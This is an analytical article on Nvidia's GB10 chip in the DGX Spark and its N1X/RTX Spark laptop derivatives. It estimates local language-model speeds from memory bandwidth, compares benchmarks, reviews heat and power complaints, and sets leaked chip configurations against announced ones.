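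**273 GB/s ÷ 2.77 GB = 99 tokens per second**

The table adds two more models from the llama.cpp test. For the mixture-of-experts models, the weights in use are assumed to take the same number of bytes each, on average, as the model's weights overall.

| Model | Software | Weights read per token | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured decode (tokens/s) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, 8-bit | SGLang | 70 GB | 3.9 | 2.7 | 69% |
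| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | Ollama | 42.5 GB | 6.4 | 4.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, 8-bit | llama.cpp | 8.1 GB | 34 | 29.4 | 87% |
| GLM 4.5 Air (mixture of experts), 4-bit | llama.cpp | 7.9 GB | 35 | 22.6 | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b (mixture of experts), 4-bit | llama.cpp | 2.8 GB | 99 | 52.9 | 54% |

Part of the shortfall comes from the memory, which delivered 70 to 94% of its rated bandwidth when Zhang and Ma measured it. Early software probably reduced speed too. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026, dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) reached 79 to 89% of the ceiling on one GB10 machine.

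The ceiling of 99 tokens per second is too high for gpt-oss-120b. Its experts use 4-bit weights, but the attention layers, which every token passes through, use longer formats. If about 30% of the weights in use are 8-bit, the chip reads about 3.5 GB per token and the ceiling falls to 77 tokens per second. The measured speed is then 69% of the ceiling, the same as for the 70-billion-weight model. Ollama keeps the attention layers in the original 16-bit format, which would help explain its lower decode speed.

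### Fast reading, slow writing

At the speeds in these tests, gpt-oss-120b needs about 6 seconds to read a 10,000-token report and 10 seconds to write a 500-token summary. Llama 3.1 70B in 8-bit form needs about 12 seconds to read the same report and three minutes to write a summary of that length. Llama has fewer weights in total, but the chip has to read roughly 25 times as much data from memory for each token Llama writes.

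Ollama also reported a prefill speed of 1,911 tokens per second for the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B, which is probably an error. That speed would require about 268 trillion operations per second, more than the GB10's limit of about 250 trillion with 8-bit numbers. In the same test, a model with less than half as many weights reached only 705 tokens per second.

A graphics card is much faster than the DGX Spark if the model fits in the card's memory. LMSYS ran gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of gpt-oss-120b, in Ollama on both the DGX Spark and an RTX 5090. The card reached 8,519 tokens per second in prefill and 205 in decode, compared with 2,053 and 49.7 on the DGX Spark, so it was about four times as fast in both phases. But gpt-oss-120b doesn't fit on the card, because it is twice as large as the card's 32 GB of memory. In *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development*, Raschka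 found that gpt-oss-20b ran no faster on the DGX Spark than on a Mac Mini with an M4 Pro chip, at about 45 tokens per second on both. He saw the major difference as the DGX Spark's ability to also run larger models.

The DGX Spark generates text more slowly as the context grows. With 32,768 tokens in the context, decode for gpt-oss-120b fell from 52.9 to 38.8 tokens per second in the llama.cpp test. Qwen3 Coder 30B A3B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, slowed more, from 60 to 28. This matters for coding agents, which often put many files into the context before they write anything.

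The llama.cpp results also show that batching helps mixture-of-experts models much less than dense ones. With 32 requests at once, total decode speed rose 13-fold for the dense Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, from 28 to 370 tokens per second, but only fivefold for the mixture-of-experts gpt-oss-120b, from 43 to 224. With two requests, the gains were 78% and 20%. Two agents running at once on gpt-oss-120b will therefore each write much more slowly than one running alone.

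### Complaints about power, heat and speed

On October 27, 2025, John Carmack, co-founder of the game studio id Software and former chief technology officer of Oculus VR, criticized the DGX Spark on X. His machine drew no more than 100 watts, although he understood it to be rated for 240, and it ran at about half the speed he expected. He wrote that it still got quite hot, and that he had seen a report of a machine restarting by itself during a long run. He asked whether Nvidia had lowered the limits before launch.

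Tom's Hardware's *AMD swoops in to help as John Carmack slams Nvidia's $4,000 DGX Spark* cited several Nvidia forum threads in which owners reported GPU crashes and shutdowns under sustained load. Nvidia had not commented publicly by then. PC Gamer's *OG Doom legend John Carmack says his Nvidia DGX Spark box has...* doubted that a chip with heat problems in a desktop box would do well in a slim laptop. The article assumed that TSMC made the chip on its older N4 process, but the GB10 uses a newer 3-nanometer process.

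Nvidia answered that only 140 of the DGX Spark's 240 watts are for the GB10, and updated its datasheet and website, so the confusion was partly its own fault. Not everyone accepted the explanation. In the forum thread *Max observed wattage*, an owner measured 180 watts at the wall, including about 10 for a monitor, while Nvidia's monitoring tool showed 87 for the GPU. He asked where the other 83 watts were going and suspected a reporting error. The network controller probably accounts for some of them, because a February 2026 software update saved up to 18 watts by switching it off when idle, according to NVIDIA's *DGX Spark Software Updates 02/2026* (2026).

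Power draw also depends on the phase of inference. An owner in the thread *GB10 (Asus GX10) GPU maxing out at 60W, firmware/platform cap?* saw the GPU use 90 watts in prefill and 45 in decode. Much of the GPU's arithmetic hardware sits idle during decode, so a low reading during a long answer is normal. The difference also suggests that a laptop with a lower power limit would lose more speed in prefill than in decode.

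Later testers found the cooling adequate for most work. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* measured about 160 watts at the wall under a heavy GPU load. The GPU stayed at or below 82 °C and ran at about 2,450 MHz, about 10% below what an RTX 5070 desktop card sustains. One corner of the case became too hot to touch comfortably, but the machine was quiet. LMSYS saw no throttling in its tests.

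Carmack divided the advertised petaflop by eight to get his expected speed of 125 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format. Law (2025) reported that Carmack measured about 60 trillion in BF16 and 480 trillion in FP4. The FP4 figure is eight times the BF16 figure, so it was probably calculated from it rather than measured separately.

The GB10 can reach a petaflop with sparsity. In the forum thread *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, a developer described a test that keeps all its numbers in the GPU's registers, so memory can't slow it down. It reached about 511 trillion FP4 operations per second, and 1,014 to 1,022 trillion with sparsity. Owners of machines from ASUS, HP, Lenovo and Nvidia repeated the test and got between 973 and 1,008 trillion with sparsity. Real FP4 matrix multiplications peaked at about 375 trillion without sparsity. The developer found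 that very large ones heated the chip enough to slow it down, so Carmack's suspicion about heat had some basis, at least for the heaviest work.

Carmack's BF16 result remains unexplained. In the thread *Detailed Compute Performance Metrics for DGX Spark*, an owner using another test program reported 213 trillion BF16 operations per second, well above Carmack's 60 and the 125 he had expected. None of these tests repeated his workload, so the cause could have been his software, his particular machine or the power limit.

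In spring 2026, owners in the thread *DGX Spark Performance Degradation* described a slowdown that could follow a crash. For one of them, the speed of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell from 63 to 29 tokens per second and stayed there until he unplugged the power supply for a few minutes. Complaints about heat continued into the summer. In the thread *DGX Spark is not suitable for professional workloads due to thermal instability*, one customer complained and another replied that his machine had run unattended every night for about six months. Forum posts can't show how common such faults are, since owners without problems have little reason to write.

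### What later software improved

In the first weeks, speed depended heavily on the program and its version. LMSYS measured 49.7 tokens per second from gpt-oss-20b in Ollama, and Ollama itself measured 58.3 ten days later with newer software. llama.cpp reached almost 80 in October. In November, LMSYS's *Optimizing GPT-OSS on NVIDIA DGX Spark* (2025) gave around 70 as the expected speed with SGLang.

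Later gains went mostly to prefill. In the llama.cpp test of gpt-oss-120b, prefill rose from 1,689 tokens per second in October to 1,937 in December 2025, and to 2,438 after further improvements for Blackwell GPUs, a total gain of 44%. Decode rose only from 52.9 to about 58 over the same period, or 9%. This is as expected, because better code can use idle arithmetic hardware but can't make the memory faster. Nvidia said in January 2026 that llama.cpp updates had sped up mixture-of-experts models by 35% on average, but didn't give separate figures for prefill and decode.

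Speculative decoding can raise decode speed much further. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a full reading of the weights, so decoding can exceed the usual limit of one token per reading. LMSYS measured up to twice the speed on models such as Llama 3.1 8B. The gain depends on how often the predictions are correct, and it shrinks when the machine is serving many requests at once.

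Nvidia's largest advertised gain combines speculative decoding with NVFP4 quantization. Nvidia reported that Qwen-235B ran up to 2.6 times as fast this way on two linked DGX Sparks as it did in an 8-bit format. Nvidia says NVFP4 saves roughly 40% of the memory, so smaller weights alone can account for a factor of about 1.7, leaving about 1.5 for speculative decoding and everything else. StorageReview's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Achieves 2.5x Performance and 8x Video Speed* repeats Nvidia's claim that important workloads had become up to 2.5 times as fast since launch, and gives Qwen-235B as its example. Someone who already used a 4-bit model in October 2025 should expect a much smaller gain.

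### What a second DGX Spark adds

Soon after launch, Nvidia ran Qwen3 235B on two DGX Sparks, which have 256 GB of memory combined. This mixture-of-experts model needs more than 120 GB even in NVFP4, and the pair generated 11.7 tokens per second. Nvidia also reported a prefill speed of 23,477 tokens per second, but that figure is unlikely to be right. The model uses 22 billion weights per token, so prefill at that rate would require slightly more than the pair's combined FP4 speed without sparsity.

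Bhimani and colleagues ran a much more thorough study with two ASUS machines, 17 versions of various models and the program vLLM. They compared two ways to divide a model. In pipeline parallelism, one machine holds the first half of the layers and the other the second half. For a single request the machines take turns, so decode is no faster than on one machine. In tensor parallelism, the machines split every layer. Both read their halves of the weights at the same time, and they combine their results about twice per layer.

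Tensor parallelism across two machines made decode 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast as on one machine for dense models, and 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast for mixture-of-experts models. The time per token for gpt-oss-120b fell from 28 to 18 milliseconds. Qwen3 235B, which needs both machines, took 60 milliseconds per token, or about 17 tokens per second. Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model with 128 billion weights in NVFP4, remained slow at fewer than five tokens per second.

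For a model that fits on one machine, quantization is a better first step than adding a second machine. Moving from 16-bit weights to NVFP4 cut the time per token by 60 to 65% in the three model families that Bhimani and colleagues compared, while adding a second machine and keeping the 16-bit weights cut it by 40 to 48%. They did not examine how much quantization harmed the answers. With many simultaneous users, two separate copies of the model, one on each machine, usually produced more total output than one copy split across both.

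Whether tensor parallelism helps depends on the network settings. It needs 64 exchanges per token for Llama 3.1 8B, each tiny, so delay matters more than bandwidth. Over TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, one exchange took 143 microseconds, or 9 milliseconds per token. With RDMA, which lets the network controllers move data without the usual work by the operating system, it took 27 microseconds, or less than 2 milliseconds per token. When Bhimani and colleagues first tested a pair in July 2026, the software had automatically fallen back to TCP, and pipeline parallelism performed better. Nvidia has since made the setup easier, and its *DGX Spark* product page now advertises groups of up to four machines.

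### What a Windows PC need not inherit

The speedup from linking depends on the ConnectX-7 network controller, which is not part of the GB10. A Windows PC without it could split a large model with another PC over an ordinary network. But a 10-gigabit port has a twentieth of the bandwidth, and the TCP results suggest that delays would cancel much of the gain in decode speed. Linking two such PCs would mainly help with running models too large for one.

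Much of the software is also built for Linux. The DGX Spark comes with Docker, a tool for running programs in ready-made packages, which let LMSYS start an SGLang server with a single command. The linking study used a Linux package of vLLM from Nvidia. Ollama and llama.cpp also exist for Windows, so their results better indicate what a Windows PC might achieve, but only if their developers support this combination of Arm processor and Nvidia GPU well. That support took time even on the DGX Spark. According to the forum thread *DGX Spark vs. Strix Halo*, an early owner had to compile llama.cpp himself because there was no ready-made version for Nvidia GPUs on Arm. Loading gpt-oss-120b then took 100 seconds, compared with 22 on a PC with AMD's Strix Halo chip.

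The DGX Spark can also run without a monitor or desktop environment, as a server that its owner reaches from another computer. GPU programs can use about 120 of its 128 GB of memory. On a laptop, Windows and other programs will probably leave less, so the largest models that fit on a DGX Spark may not fit there.

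## July 2025 to May 2026: the rumors and the leaked N1X and N1 configurations

The DGX Spark's test results are a good guide to N1X laptops only if both use the same chip design. Nvidia didn't announce the N1X until June 2026, but by then several leaks and a remark by Huang had made it fairly clear that they do.

### Benchmark entries

Geekbench is a benchmark program with a public database of results and hardware details. In July 2025, someone with a pre-production N1X computer uploaded a result from Geekbench's OpenCL test, which runs on the GPU. According to heise online, the entry listed 20 CPU cores in two groups of ten, 48 GPU units (6,144 CUDA cores) and 128 GB of memory. The GB10 has the same number of CPU cores and the same memory capacity, and its GPU also has 6,144 cores, according to a listing for an award at the Computex trade fair. heise online concluded that the two chips were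 probably identical or almost identical. The N1X also appeared in the database of FurMark, a program that puts a heavy load on the GPU, according to KitGuru's *Benchmark listings reveal 20 CPU cores and 48 SM GPU*.

The entry was much less useful as a measure of speed. Geekbench read a GPU clock speed of 1,048 MHz, which gives:

**6,144 cores × 2 operations × 1.048 GHz = 12.9 trillion operations per second**

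An RTX 5070 reaches 31 trillion floating-point operations per second. The GPU in the finished DGX Spark runs at about 2,450 MHz under load, so the early N1X machine either ran very slowly or reported the wrong clock speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia N1X SoC leaks with the same number of CUDA cores* called the chip an early engineering sample but said it was already faster than every modern integrated GPU. A reader replied that AMD's Strix Halo scored 94% higher in the same test.

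### Huang's remark about the N1

Huang said on September 18, 2025, that the N1 would go into the DGX Spark and "many other versions of products like that". He was speaking in a webcast with Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, about a new partnership between their companies. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang confirms the upcoming N1 APU* and Tom's Hardware both took his remark as confirmation that the N1 and the GB10 were the same chip.

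Huang said "N1", not "N1X", and didn't mention Windows. He probably meant the whole family of chips. The documents that leaked in May 2026 list at most 12 CPU cores for the plain N1, so it can't be the 20-core chip in the DGX Spark. His remark is good evidence that the GB10 belongs to this family, but not that every chip in the family uses the same silicon.

### A motherboard for sale

In April 2026, a seller on Goofish, a Chinese resale site, offered a laptop motherboard for 9,999 yuan, or about $1,400. The seller described it as an engineering sample of an "Nvidia N1 AI book". TechSpot (2026) reproduces an April 9 post about it and notes that the listing has since disappeared.

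The photographs show a processor made of two dies, like the GB10, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA N1 Laptop Motherboard Leaks With 128GB RAM And More Surprises*. Eight memory packages surround it and appear to hold 16 GB each, for a total of 128 GB. They run at 8.533 billion transfers per second, as in the DGX Spark, so a 256-bit connection would again provide 273 GB/s. HotHardware gives 267 GB/s, apparently because it divided by 1,024 instead of 1,000.

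The board has no ConnectX-7 and no 10-gigabit network chip. It has Wi-Fi, an HDMI port, two USB ports, a headphone jack and two slots for small SSDs. Tom's Hardware's *Alleged images of the long-awaited Nvidia N1/N1X SoC surface on laptop motherboard* noted a large cutout for a fan and said the board most likely came from a 14-inch laptop. The article also described strong power circuits, which suggested the chip would draw a lot of power.

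The seller called the chip an N1, but it was probably an N1X, because it had more than 64 GB of memory. According to the documents leaked in May, the N1 supports at most 64 GB and the N1X up to 128 GB. PC makers had been testing the chips for some time by then. A shipping document for a Dell XPS laptop with an N1 engineering sample had leaked in January.

### Why the Windows machines were late

Rumors of an Nvidia processor for Windows PCs began in 2023 and pointed to a release in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's new consumer desktop PC chip reportedly delayed well into 2026*. Nvidia and MediaTek originally aimed for the third quarter of 2025, according to TweakTown. The first laptops arrived about a year later.

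Most public explanations for the N1X's delay date from July 2025. Chen and Wang's *Nvidia and MediaTek delay AI PC launch to 2026*, in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, cited supply-chain sources for a delay to the first quarter of 2026. It blamed Microsoft's Windows schedule, continuing revisions to the chip and weak laptop demand. TrendForce's *NVIDIA and MediaTek Reportedly Delay N1X Processor Launch* (2025) summarizes an article in another Taiwanese newspaper, Commercial Times, which gave almost the same reasons. According to that article, Nvidia was considering a new version of the N1X, which it described as a modified GB10. The two newspapers may have relied on the same people, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. heise online's own sources expected a launch in the second quarter of 2026.

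SemiAccurate, a website run by the journalist Charlie Demerjian, put most of the blame on faults in the chip. Demerjian (2025), in *Nvidia's CPU dreams hit another delay*, wrote that Nvidia had fixed one serious problem without making new silicon, but that another had just appeared. In October 2025, SemiAccurate's *Nvidia Pulls A PR Stunt For The GB10/N1X 'Release'* (2025) claimed that the chip still had a long list of serious faults and couldn't run Windows reliably. In May 2026, Demerjian (2026), in *Nvidia Finally 'Launches' N1X/GB10 At Computex*, named the display controller and power delivery among the problems the site had already reported. He had also heard that Nvidia would block Linux on the consumer machines, although Linux runs on the same silicon in the DGX Spark.

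SemiAccurate's claims are hard to check because its sources are anonymous and its technical details are behind a paywall. Its record on this chip is mixed. In October 2025 it correctly expected the Windows version to appear in June 2026. It also dismissed the DGX Spark's launch as a publicity stunt with a few dozen machines for the press, but within weeks owners of GB10 computers from several manufacturers were publishing test results.

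Both dies in the DGX Spark carry 2024 dates, and a major redesign in 2025 to fix the alleged faults would normally have left a later one. This fits ServeTheHome's report that the first silicon worked without corrections, and Demerjian's claim that Nvidia solved the first problem without new silicon, perhaps through firmware. It fits less well with heise online's *RTX Spark* (2026), which attributes the DGX Spark's delay to errors in the chip design, unless those errors also had a software workaround. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (CPU from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026) describes a chip from a DGX Spark, so the dates can't rule out a revised version for laptops.

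Problems with Windows are the best-supported explanation for the last year of the delay. The GB10 was good enough to sell in a Linux computer in October 2025, which suggests the remaining trouble was specific to Windows or to laptops. In June 2026, heise online reported that Windows still had significant problems on the N1X. It suspected these were one reason Microsoft had released a separate version of Windows, called 26H1, for selected machines. That version already ran on laptops with Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2, another Arm chip, so by then Windows on Arm in general was no longer delaying Nvidia.

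The hardware could still be partly at fault, because a faulty display controller or poor power management would matter much more in a laptop than in a mini-PC that many owners use without a monitor. In that case, Nvidia and Microsoft could each have had reason to blame the other. Weak demand is the least convincing explanation. It might have made the companies less eager to launch, but it can't explain why the laptops weren't ready.

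One later rumor got the timing right. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia N1X leak points to limited 2026 availability* (2026), published in April, reported claims from the YouTube channel Moore's Law is Dead. The channel's sources expected a presentation at Computex, the first laptops in October, and wide availability only in early 2027. They also said the N1X still had many bugs.

### The four leaked configurations

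On May 31, 2026, the day before the expected announcement, the hardware news site VideoCardz published specifications for four chips, citing internal Nvidia documents. The table combines details from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's long-awaited N1/N1X SoC specs leak ahead of Computex launch* and Notebookcheck's *Nvidia's N1X and N1 processors leak in full ahead of launch*. The row for CPU cores gives the number of fast Cortex-X925 cores first, then the number of power-saving Cortex-A725 cores.

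| | N1X, 20 cores | N1X, 18 cores | N1, 12 cores | N1, 10 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 10 + 10 | 9 + 9 | 8 + 4 | 7 + 3 |
| SMs | 48 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| CUDA cores | 6,144 | 5,120 | 2,560 | 2,048 |
| Power, CPU and GPU together | 45–80 W | 45–80 W | 18–45 W | 18–45 W |
| LPDDR5X memory | 16–128 GB | 16–128 GB | 8–64 GB | 8–64 GB |
| Memory channels | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| PCIe 5.0 lanes | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
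| PCIe 4.0 lanes | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| SSDs, at most | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each SM has 128 CUDA cores, so the smallest chip, with 16 SMs, would have 2,048, the number in both Tom's Hardware and Notebookcheck. OC3D printed 2,560, the same number it gave for the 12-core N1, which must be a copying error. All three sites were repeating VideoCardz's report, so they can't independently confirm each other.

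OC3D also called the N1X versions "N1X 675" and "N1X 650", with question marks. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article pointed to listings for Lenovo's Yoga Pro 7 laptop that used these names. The prices were above €3,000 with 32 GB of memory and above €4,000 with 64 GB. Tom's Hardware itself expected N1X laptops to cost more than $2,000 and suggested the N1 could be attractive in laptops under $1,500.

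The SSD counts are consistent with the PCIe 5.0 lane counts. A fast SSD normally uses four lanes, so 12 lanes are enough for three SSDs and eight for two. The N1X's 12 lanes are also consistent with the GB10. In the DGX Spark, eight PCIe 5.0 lanes go to the ConnectX-7, so a total of 12 would leave four for an SSD.

### What the configurations would mean for local models

The two N1X versions have the same memory system, so the upper limit on decode speed is the same for both. The 18-core version has five-sixths of the SMs and would be up to 17% slower in prefill at the same clock speed. The difference in a laptop could be smaller, because a GPU with fewer active SMs can usually run them at a higher clock speed within a fixed power limit. If the 18-core version is much cheaper, it could be the better choice for someone who mostly has short conversations with a large model.

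The N1 is a much weaker chip for this purpose. A channel of LPDDR5X memory is 16 bits wide, so the N1X's 16 channels make up a 256-bit connection and the N1's eight channels a 128-bit one. With memory as fast as the DGX Spark's, the N1's bandwidth would be:

**16 bytes × 8.533 billion transfers per second = 137 GB/s**

An 8-billion-weight model that takes up 4 GB could then generate at most 34 tokens per second, compared with 68 on the N1X. Prefill would slow down even more, since the larger N1 has only 42% of the full N1X's SMs. The N1's 64 GB memory limit also rules out gpt-oss-120b, whose file alone is 63.4 GB.

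The N1 would be a reasonable chip for small models, although another reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article considered its bandwidth and memory limit basically fatal for AI use. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, of which it uses 3 billion per token, takes up about 15 GB at 4 bits per weight. On the N1, it could generate at most about 90 tokens per second, which is more than most people need. However, the N1 would lack the large memory that makes the DGX Spark worth buying.

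### How cut-down chips arise

Chipmakers produce many dies at once on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. Tiny defects are unavoidable, and one in the wrong place can ruin a die. But GPUs consist largely of identical SMs, so the manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip as a model with fewer SMs. It can do the same with faulty CPU cores.

Nvidia doesn't publish its defect rates, but suppose each SM has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. The chance that all 48 work is then 0.99 to the power of 48, or 62%, so Nvidia would have to throw away 38% of its GPU dies if it sold only perfect ones. Nearly all of the imperfect dies still have at least 40 working SMs, so Nvidia can use them in a 40-SM product.

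The GB10 has separate CPU and GPU dies, so a defect in one doesn't affect the other. But Nvidia can pair a GPU die that has a few faulty SMs with a CPU die that has a faulty core, which could explain why the 18-core N1X has fewer CPU cores and fewer SMs than the full chip.

Companies also sell cut-down chips for reasons other than defects. Some dies have no defects but need too much power at the required speed, and switching off some cores brings them within the power limit. A company may also switch off working cores when it wants a cheaper product and has enough good dies, because few buyers would pay extra for the expensive version if both were equally fast.

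Nvidia sometimes switches off a large part of a GPU. According to a leak described in TweakTown's *New GeForce RTX 5070 version coming with larger GB203 die* (2026), Nvidia is preparing an RTX 5070 with the larger die from the RTX 5080. The RTX 5080 has 84 SMs and the RTX 5070 has 48, so 36 SMs, or 43%, would be switched off.

### Is the N1 a cut-down GB10 or a separate chip?

The 18-core N1X is almost certainly a cut-down version of the GB10 design, since it has the same memory channels and PCIe lanes and only slightly fewer cores. It is less clear whether the N1 is also a cut-down GB10, because Nvidia would have to switch off 28 of the GB10's 48 SMs (58%) for the 12-core version and 32 (67%) for the 10-core version.

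Before the configurations leaked, several writers expected cut-down chips. Tom's Hardware suggested after Huang's remark that the N1 might be a GB10 that fell slightly short of full specification. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Tips Hand On N1 AI PC Chip Plans* argued that the GB10's memory is too slow for such a large GPU in games, so a version with fewer SMs would make sense. This argument fits the 18-core N1X better than the N1. With 40 SMs, the N1X has 6.8 GB/s of bandwidth per SM, compared with 5.7 for the full GB10. The 12-core N1 has 20 SMs but only half the bandwidth, so it also has 6.8 GB/s per SM.

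The leaked N1 figures are all consistent with the chip being a cut-down GB10. The N1 has fewer cores, memory channels and PCIe lanes, and Nvidia could make it from a GB10 by switching off cores and leaving some channels and lanes unconnected. Using existing dies would also save the large cost of designing another 3-nanometer chip, which might decide the matter if Nvidia expected to sell only a few N1s.

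Random defects, however, can't produce enough chips of this kind. At a 1% fault rate per SM, a die with 28 faulty SMs would almost never occur, so most of the SMs Nvidia switched off would be working ones. Each N1 would also need two 3-nanometer dies and the same advanced packaging as an N1X, so it would cost almost as much to make and be a poor basis for a cheaper laptop chip.

The core counts also look more like those of two separate chips, each with a full and a cut-down version. The smaller N1X has one fewer fast core and one fewer power-saving core than the full N1X, and the 10-core N1 differs from the 12-core N1 in the same way. The GPUs follow a similar pattern, with 40 of 48 SMs in the smaller N1X and 16 of 20 in the smaller N1. If the 12-core N1 came from a GB10, Nvidia would have switched off six of the ten power-saving cores but only two of the fast ones, which would be a strange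 choice for a chip intended for thin, low-power laptops.

Nvidia could also connect a new, smaller GPU die to MediaTek's existing CPU die. But the CPU die contains the memory controller, and according to the leak, the N1 has half the memory channels and fewer PCIe lanes and CPU cores. Nvidia would still be paying for a CPU die with much of its hardware unused.

The N1 seems most likely to be a separate, smaller chip, but proving it would require opening one and measuring its dies. Rumors of a second chip under other names don't settle the question, because they came without specifications. TrendForce mentioned an "N1C" for consumers, and Notebookcheck mentioned an "N1V" that it thought might be an N1X with fewer GPU cores.

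Whether the N1 is a cut-down GB10 or a separate chip could affect when a cheaper machine arrives. If it is a cut-down GB10, Nvidia could introduce it fairly quickly using existing silicon. A separate chip would need its own production and testing, and Nvidia could cancel it without affecting the N1X. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils RTX Spark chip for consumer PCs* reports that Nvidia intends to release cheaper versions of RTX Spark later, but these need not be the N1 from the leaked documents.

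### How much documents from 2024 can establish

Tom's Hardware wrote that the leaked documents came from 2024. According to Notebookcheck and OC3D, the date appears on only one of them, so the others could be newer.

A document from 2024 could already describe the full N1X accurately, because MediaTek had probably finished the layout of the GB10's CPU die by the end of August that year. The layout sets the maximum number of CPU cores, memory channels and PCIe lanes, and Nvidia can only disable some of them afterward.

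The power limits are much less certain, because a manufacturer can change them late in development. In July 2025, Tom's Hardware gave a limit of about 120 watts for the whole chip, and in April 2026, Moore's Law is Dead gave 65 to 120 watts, but the leaked documents give 45 to 80 watts. Clock speeds and product names can also change until shortly before launch. The memory range shows what the chip supports, but not which capacities PC makers would offer or at what price.

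The documents are least reliable on the smaller chips, because in 2024 Nvidia couldn't yet know how many GB10 dies would have faults, or how strong demand for Windows laptops with Arm processors would be two years later. Notebookcheck warned that some of the four models might never reach the market, but Nvidia kept both N1X versions. *RTX Spark To Have Two Variants With Different CUDA Core Counts* (Sohail, 2026) reported that Nvidia's Windows drivers listed two RTX Spark chips with different CUDA core counts in July 2026. Nvidia confirmed the 20-core and 18-core versions that September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops*.

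## June to September 2026: what Nvidia announced and how it compares with the leak

Nvidia announced RTX Spark in Taipei on June 1, 2026, a day after VideoCardz published the leaked configurations. Nvidia says the chip has 20 CPU cores, 6,144 CUDA cores, up to 128 GB of unified memory and a speed of up to 1 petaflop. The core counts and memory capacity match both the full N1X in the leak and the GB10 in the DGX Spark.

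PC makers were to release small desktops and laptops with 14- to 16-inch screens in the fall. The thinnest laptops would be 14 millimeters thick, and the lightest would weigh three pounds. Nvidia gave no prices and published no benchmarks, and ServeTheHome's *NVIDA Introduces RTX Spark* (2026) called the announcement closer to a teaser than a technical briefing. Nvidia also did not disclose the memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a language model can generate text.

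### What Nvidia promised for local AI

Nvidia presented RTX Spark mainly as a computer for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files or operating other software. It said the chip could run models with 120 billion parameters, but didn't say whether it meant mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or models that use all of them. The claim was credible, because gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model, had already reached 41 to 55 tokens per second on the DGX Spark. A model that used all 120 billion weights for every token would take up about 60 GB at 4 bits per weight, and would generate at most 4.5 tokens per second at the DGX Spark's bandwidth.

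Georgi Gerganov, the founder of llama.cpp, was more specific in a statement for Nvidia's announcement. He praised the laptops for "multiplying the amount of context processing", which means faster prefill, but did not say the same about decode. Both points fit the DGX Spark's results well.

Nvidia also promised "all-day battery life" and, in a post about Microsoft's Build conference, "full AI and graphics performance unplugged". A laptop can't offer both at once. MSI's RTX Spark laptop has a 99.9 watt-hour battery. A chip running at 80 watts, the upper limit for laptops, would drain it in 75 minutes, and one running at 45 watts in a little over two hours, not counting the screen. All-day battery life is therefore possible only with light work, and a laptop running an agent all afternoon needs to be plugged in.

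Nvidia did publish some software speed figures that week. Nvidia's *Build Personal AI Agents on Windows PCs with New Tools* (2026) reports that llama.cpp had become twice as fast with Qwen's dense 27-billion-weight models and 1.6 times as fast with its 35-billion-weight mixture-of-experts models. Part of the gain came from a form of speculative decoding, and part from letting one GPU kernel start before the previous one finishes. Nvidia didn't name the computer it tested. Both improvements were already available for existing Nvidia GPUs, so they are no reason to prefer RTX Spark.

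### The two versions confirmed in September

On September 3, at the IFA trade fair in Berlin, Nvidia confirmed that it would sell two versions of the N1X. The full version has 20 CPU cores, 6,144 CUDA cores and 24 to 128 GB of memory, and is for laptops and mini-PCs. The smaller version has 18 CPU cores, 5,120 CUDA cores and 24 to 32 GB, and is for laptops only. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia still hadn't specified much beyond core counts and memory. At the fair, Lenovo and Acer showed new machines, a convertible laptop and a mini-PC.

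Nvidia has since raised the smaller version's memory limit to 64 GB. Its product page listed the new limit in November, along with power limits, which were missing in September. The first mini-PCs, from ASUS, Dell and MSI, went on sale on November 18, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*.

The next table compares the leaked documents with what Nvidia has confirmed.

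| | Leak, May 2026 | Nvidia, September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full N1X, CPU cores | 20 | 20 |
| Full N1X, CUDA cores | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| Full N1X, memory | 16–128 GB | 24–128 GB |
| Smaller N1X, CPU cores | 18 | 18 |
| Smaller N1X, CUDA cores | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Smaller N1X, memory | 16–128 GB | 24–32 GB, later up to 64 GB |
| Power in laptops | 45–80 W | 45–80 W |
| Power in desktops | not given | 140 W |
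| Form factors | not given | Full version: laptops and mini-PCs. Smaller version: laptops |
| Memory channels | 16 | not stated |
| PCIe | 12 lanes of 5.0, 5 lanes of 4.0 | 5.0, number of lanes not stated |
| N1 with 12 or 10 CPU cores | 2,560 or 2,048 CUDA cores, up to 64 GB | not announced |

The leak was right about every core count and about laptop power. The 140-watt figure for desktops is new and equals the GB10's limit in the DGX Spark.

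Memory is the main difference. The smaller version's lower limit is probably a commercial decision, because the leaked documents give both versions the same number of memory channels, and Nvidia doubled the limit within a few months without changing the core counts. For local AI, the limit matters more than the missing cores. The smaller N1X could in principle generate text as fast as the full one, but in a 32 GB laptop it can't hold the large models that are the main reason to buy this design. With 64 GB, it can hold a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B, which takes up 42.5 GB.

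### What became of the N1

Nvidia has not announced the N1. In November 2026, its product page still listed only the two N1X versions, and the company had given no date or price for anything smaller.

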